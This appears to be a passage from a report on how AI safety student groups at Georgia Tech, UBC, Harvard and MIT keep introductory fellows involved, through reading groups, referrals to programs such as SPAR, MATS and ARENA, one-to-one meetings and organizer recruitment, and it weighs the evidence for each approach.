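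However, UBC's figure measures attendance during the program, while Georgia Tech's measures how many people stayed with the group afterwards. When Lucy and Josh wrote up their results, "a couple" of UBC's participants were still meeting every week over the summer. If that means two of 15, it is 13%, compared with 5% at Georgia Tech. This gap is much smaller, and with so few people it could easily be chance. A couple of UBC's participants were interested in applying to fellowships, but the organizers hadn't heard of any acceptances. Some of the other 38 people at Georgia Tech may also have benefited, by learning what they needed and taking it elsewhere.

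Georgia Tech now runs self-contained workshops of two to three hours, each on one part of the field. A two-hour workshop on AI security drew 22 fellows. The organizers are also helping ARENA produce shorter exercises. The organizers say the workshops cost much less and achieve similar results for motivated people. That's believable if the comparison is with a program that kept two of 40 people. But a few hours can't replace a curriculum that takes five weeks full-time, so a workshop is probably better for helping fellows decide whether to study the subject than for teaching it.

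*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* instead recommends keeping the longer programs but restricting them to highly skilled people. That would probably improve completion rates, but it would exclude most people who have just finished an introductory course.

### Advanced reading groups

Reading groups take less work for everyone, and they can give experienced members a reason to keep coming. In autumn 2022, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment were busy with beginners, and the MIT group didn't hold advanced meetings until late in the term. The organizers believe this is partly why it never developed a strong community like the Harvard group's.

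An MIT reading group on the science of deep learning, which tries to explain how neural networks learn, had about eight active participants. The organizers had hoped it would attract newcomers. It wasn't very good at that, but it kept experienced members engaged and generated research ideas. Georgia Tech's reading group for graduate students averaged eight people in 2025-26, about five of them regulars, and led to one research project.

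Eight people is not many for universities of this size, though 30 would be too many for a good research discussion. The bigger uncertainty is how many of the regulars had taken the introductory fellowship, which neither group reports. A graduate student who already reads machine-learning papers might also have stayed involved without a reading group.

Groups that anyone can join have had more trouble. UBC's weekly drop-in policy reading group averaged about five people, and facilitators spent two to four hours a week preparing for it. Lucy and Josh recommend a program that asks for more commitment. They also held a discussion every two weeks on topics that participants suggested. Six to nine people usually came, but their perspectives were so different that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding. EA Cambridge had much the same problem in 2020, before it created the introductory course.

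An advanced group can avoid this by admitting only people who have taken the course. One of the Harvard and MIT organizers advised running something more structured for members without that background. At Harvard, the group often read a paper that someone had requested in the group chat. The organizer didn't think this method was especially good, but it mostly worked. It must also have taken far less preparation than UBC's sessions. An organizer who does research can save even more time by choosing papers they already wanted to read, as *The Short Timelines Strategy* suggests.

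Fellows may not need a reading group on their own campus. BlueDot Impact gave an organizer $3,000 to lead a weekly group on evaluating AI models, then funded others on AI governance and on AI and cybersecurity. The groups together had about 120 attendees a week in April 2026, and BlueDot hoped to reach 300. These numbers don't show how many attendees are former fellows or how long they keep coming. But a student group with only two or three interested fellows could point them to one of these groups before trying to start its own.

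## Do personal follow-up and prompts to apply elsewhere help?

Instead of running a second program itself, a student group can tell fellows about existing programs or give individual help to those who seem most likely to continue. Telling fellows about programs is easy, but there is little sign that it changes what they do, and the best-known programs reject most applicants. There are some impressive stories about individual help, but they come from organizers who chose whom to help.

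### Lists of next steps

An organizer at the University of Michigan who had run a course on the technical AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum gave participants a document of next steps at the end of the semester, and later published a version for other groups. It recommended an online board of jobs, internships and programs, and career advising from 80,000 Hours, a service for people who want high-impact careers. It also linked to exercises, project ideas, machine-learning courses, newsletters and a long list of organizations. One commenter welcomed the document because participants had been asking for concrete things to do during or after the course.

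That suggests people want a list, but the organizer published no figures on how many participants opened the document or followed its advice. A long list also leaves most of the choosing to the reader. For example, the organizer suggested experimenting with how much to learn before starting a project, which is sensible but hard to act on after a few weeks of reading. And lists go out of date. This one describes MATS as a program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but MATS is now an independent nonprofit.

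Lists can also refer people to courses they have already taken. Someone who collected rejection letters from about 20 AI safety organizations found that almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, whose curriculum many student groups already use. A fellow who has just finished that curriculum and applies for something harder may get a letter suggesting that they take it again.

According to Lucy and Josh, UBC's next organizers plan a guide that matches the prerequisites of programs like SPAR with research opportunities at UBC. This should be more useful than a general list because students could use it to see which skills they lack and where on campus they could learn them.

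### Referring fellows to other programs

The organizers from 13 groups who pooled their opinions in 2024 broadly agreed on referring members to SPAR, MATS or MARS, a research program in Cambridge, England. Groups could then spend their time on activities only a local group can run. This makes sense as long as fellows apply and have a reasonable chance of getting in.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had fellows spend a week or two on ideas from SPAR's project page, which is much more than a recommendation. No independent projects followed, but the group doesn't report how many fellows took part or how many later applied to SPAR. It does list "many SPAR streams" among its members' placements. The exercise may still have helped some fellows write better applications.

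Other programs are hard to get into. The Georgia Tech group helped build SPAR, but Yixiong and Parv found that it quickly filled up with applicants. They ran their own study groups on ARENA's materials because ARENA has few places and seemed to focus on professionals changing careers.

Of these programs, SPAR is the most open to beginners. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, it accepts anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals with a relevant technical or policy background, for 5 to 20 hours a week. It doesn't require research experience, and many of its participants have none. The program grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later.

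The chance of getting in depends partly on how many projects a person applies to. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives these acceptance rates for fall 2025:

| Projects applied to | Applicants accepted to at least one |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

Mentors judge each application separately, so applying to more projects should help. But people who send ten applications may also be keener or better qualified, so a fellow can't count on going from 13% to 33% just by applying to more projects. Choosing less popular projects may matter as much, since one project drew 249 applications that fall and another drew five. An organizer who helps fellows pick six suitable projects probably does more for them than one who posts a link.

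Competition may have increased since then. Kairos's figures for its latest round imply an acceptance rate somewhat above 8%, if each application came from a different person.

SPAR advises technical applicants to complete ARENA's curriculum and do some independent research, such as replicating a paper. For policy applicants, it suggests strong writing samples, perhaps a class paper on AI policy. The technical advice is hard for student groups to use, because fellows at Georgia Tech tended to abandon these activities. The policy advice is easier to follow, since a student has to write the class paper anyway.

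ARENA's own program is more demanding. It expected to take about 30 people for its October 2026 round in London. Applicants needed strong Python skills and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and had to pass a coding assessment and an interview. The call for applicants gives no acceptance rate. One of the program's stated goals is to speed up participants' career transitions, which supports Georgia Tech's impression of its intended audience. ARENA covers travel, housing and food, so money is less of a barrier than time. The course ran full-time from October 5 to November 6, with only the first week optional, so most students would have had to miss a month of classes.

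MATS expects the most experience. MATS (2026) describes an ideal applicant who knows as much about the field as a graduate of BlueDot's technical or governance course, and who also has either technical research experience, generally at a postgraduate level, or a policy background. Some fellows were admitted without meeting all the criteria, but an introductory course provides only the knowledge of the field.

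MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts the acceptance rate for the summer 2026 round at 5.7%. Policy students had even longer odds, with 17 offers among the 445 people who selected the policy and strategy track. In the empirical track, the largest, MATS calculated a score for each applicant:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS then reduced the research part by 15% or 40% if the applicant's experience was less relevant to the projects they wanted. If each part were marked out of ten, an applicant with 8 for research, 6 for technical skills and 8 for soft skills would score 7.3 if their research was directly relevant and 5.7 if it came from a distant field. A reading course probably adds little to any of the three parts.

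More people are also applying. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,296 completed applications for one round and 2,210 for the next. MATS has since moved to three rounds a year to expand its capacity. It encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied several times, so a fellow who is rejected early loses little except time and morale.

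The Catalyst Program, a newer program, offers undergraduates online projects with a mentor. Its organizers especially want students who have just finished an introductory fellowship and are looking for something to do. It accepts graduate students and even very experienced undergraduates as mentors, which should make mentors easier to find. But it also covers global health and animal welfare, so only some of its projects concern AI safety. Its autumn 2026 round ends on December 7, so it's too early to know how many participants will continue.

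In order of the experience they expect, the programs look like this:

| Program | Experience expected | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Undergraduates, including those fresh from an introductory course | not given | not given |
| SPAR | Relevant background, but research experience not required | 130+ projects (spring 2026) | 13–33% (fall 2025) |
| ARENA | Good Python and some university-level mathematics | about 30 | not given |
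| MATS | Usually postgraduate research or a policy background | 126 offers | 5.7% |

Fellows don't necessarily have to do these programs in sequence. In the informal analysis of alumni from nine later-stage fellowships, only 80 of 647 people (12.4%) had done another fellowship first. Among 218 MATS alumni, 13 had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, in either direction, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Even if all of them had done MATS second, they would make up only about 6% and 3% of the MATS alumni.

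The analysis can't show whether introductory courses contribute few people to these programs. It is unclear whether it counted introductory courses as fellowships, and none appears among the most common links it lists. The data also came from LinkedIn, where people are less likely to mention junior programs. Many of the other 567 people could have started in a student reading group.

### One-to-one meetings

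Georgia Tech's organizers think one-to-one meetings are probably the most underused tool a group has. They argue that people rarely give up their default career after reading blogs and listening to speakers. In a conversation, an organizer can find out what each person thinks about AI safety and tailor advice to them.

The group's leaders hold about four such meetings a week with new people, or about 24 over a six-week course. The group accepted 80 people into its courses in fall 2025 and 89 the following spring, so even if every meeting were with a different fellow, fewer than a third would get one before the course ended. The organizers have accepted this limit and advise concentrating on a few highly motivated members. They recommend these people for research projects, send them to workshops and tell them they would make good organizers. In 2025-26, the group also took promising members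 and organizers on trips to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley.

The organizers describe three successes that came from meetings like these. In one, Yixiong had dinner with Parv and brought him into the organizing team within about a week. Parv later did the Astra fellowship, another selective program, and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. In another, a person met the organizers to talk about his own research, kept in touch and went on to MATS.

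These stories are encouraging, but the second person was already doing research, and Parv may have been easy to persuade. The organizers don't report how many meetings had no effect. At four a week, they would hold over 100 in an academic year, so a few successes could make the effort worthwhile or could reflect who was likely to come to a meeting.

Concentrating on a few people also relies on the organizers' judgment, and they admit that their selection of applicants is noisy. They should judge better after watching someone for six weeks, but they could still easily overlook a quiet fellow who did all the reading. A short meeting with everyone who finishes would reduce that risk. Because half of technical fellows drop out, it would take much less time than meeting everyone who starts.

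### Recruiting fellows as organizers

Asking a fellow to help run the group gives them an immediate reason to stay, and the work doesn't require research skills. Each semester, Yixiong and Parv invited promising graduates of the course to apply as organizers. The group now tries candidates out for two weeks before choosing among them. This lets it see whether they answer messages, finish tasks, work well with others and care enough to put in the time, which are hard to judge from an application. New organizers then meet an experienced one for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two.

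UBC had less trouble finding organizers than facilitators. Only one first-term participant wanted to facilitate, but Lucy and Josh's leadership team grew from four people to 12 over the year. Three people volunteered at the group's launch event, and two of them became core members. Someone who isn't ready to lead a discussion might still be willing to book rooms or write emails.

Groups regularly need new organizers because students graduate. Lucy and Josh recommend speaking individually to the most engaged members well before the end of the year. New organizers can also get outside support. Before their first term, Lucy and Josh took part in what is now Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, which helped them plan the year and apply for funding.

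Organizing may replace the work it was supposed to lead to. A student who spends ten hours a week on catering and room bookings counts as retained, but may learn little about AI safety. At Georgia Tech, newer organizers handle most of these logistics so that experienced ones can concentrate on research and policy. This is efficient for the group, but it benefits newcomers only if they move on to more substantial work.

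### Georgia Tech's placements

The Georgia Tech group's 15 or more placements came in 2025-26, which its organizers call an outlier year. Destinations included MATS, METR and the Georgia House of Representatives. Fifteen placements would equal about 9% of the 169 people the group accepted into its courses that year, but this may not be a reliable success rate.

But not all of the 15 were among the 169. Some were organizers, and some had probably taken the course in an earlier year. If six of the 15 were outside the 169, then nine of the 169 found roles, or about 5%. On the other hand, some of the 169 will find roles later, especially those who only started in the spring.

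Even a correct rate would not show how much the personal attention helped, because the organizers gave most of it to people they already expected to do well. Suppose they had picked out 20 fellows and ten of them found roles, compared with five of the other 149. The rates would be 50% and 3%, but organizers who were good at spotting talent could get the same result even if their help made no difference.

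### Graduate students or beginners

Organizers who can give individual help to only a few people have to choose whom to help. In 2025, Yixiong and Parv planned to shift their efforts toward graduate students, partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive soon. They estimated that even a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, whereas most graduate students would only need to redirect their research. They also found graduate students less flaky, which matters for retention regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

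The University of Chicago commenter who favors giving beginners a first research experience disagreed, arguing that very junior students have a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR, so a local group can help them a lot by taking them on. The commenter thought this might save a student about a year, though reaching a good research organization would still take at least three years in total.

The commenter accepted that this is too slow if AI transforms the world within a couple of years, but thought that unlikely and admitted that this view might bias the argument. The commenter also argued that it makes sense for student groups to plan for having five years or longer, because they can achieve more in that case. Students who are most serious about short timelines tend to drop out of university anyway, as three had done at Chicago.

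The Georgia Tech organizers replied that they wanted to reserve research places for the best people, and that a first publication in AI safety is worth more than a first experience of research. They also expected undergraduates to learn the necessary skills elsewhere soon. They may, but a student who learns machine learning elsewhere won't necessarily use it on AI safety.

Georgia Tech's admissions in fall 2025 were consistent with the plan. The group accepted 27 of the 54 graduate students who applied to its technical course but only 18 of 67 undergraduates, though the graduate students may have written stronger applications. The gap narrowed in spring, when fewer people applied and the group accepted about three quarters of the undergraduates and four fifths of the graduate students. Over the academic year, its technical and policy courses took 70 undergraduates and 72 graduate students,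 but the organizers haven't published how many of each stayed involved.

Most organizers in the 2024 discussions had trouble attracting graduate students, and some suggested offering them mentoring or leadership roles, such as running a reading group. A group that did this could have its graduate students supervise beginners, and would have less need to choose between graduate students and beginners.

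Yixiong and Parv still recommended bringing many first-year students into introductory courses, because these students are often undecided about their careers and can help run the group for several years. They disagree with the Chicago commenter mainly about who should get the scarce research places afterwards.
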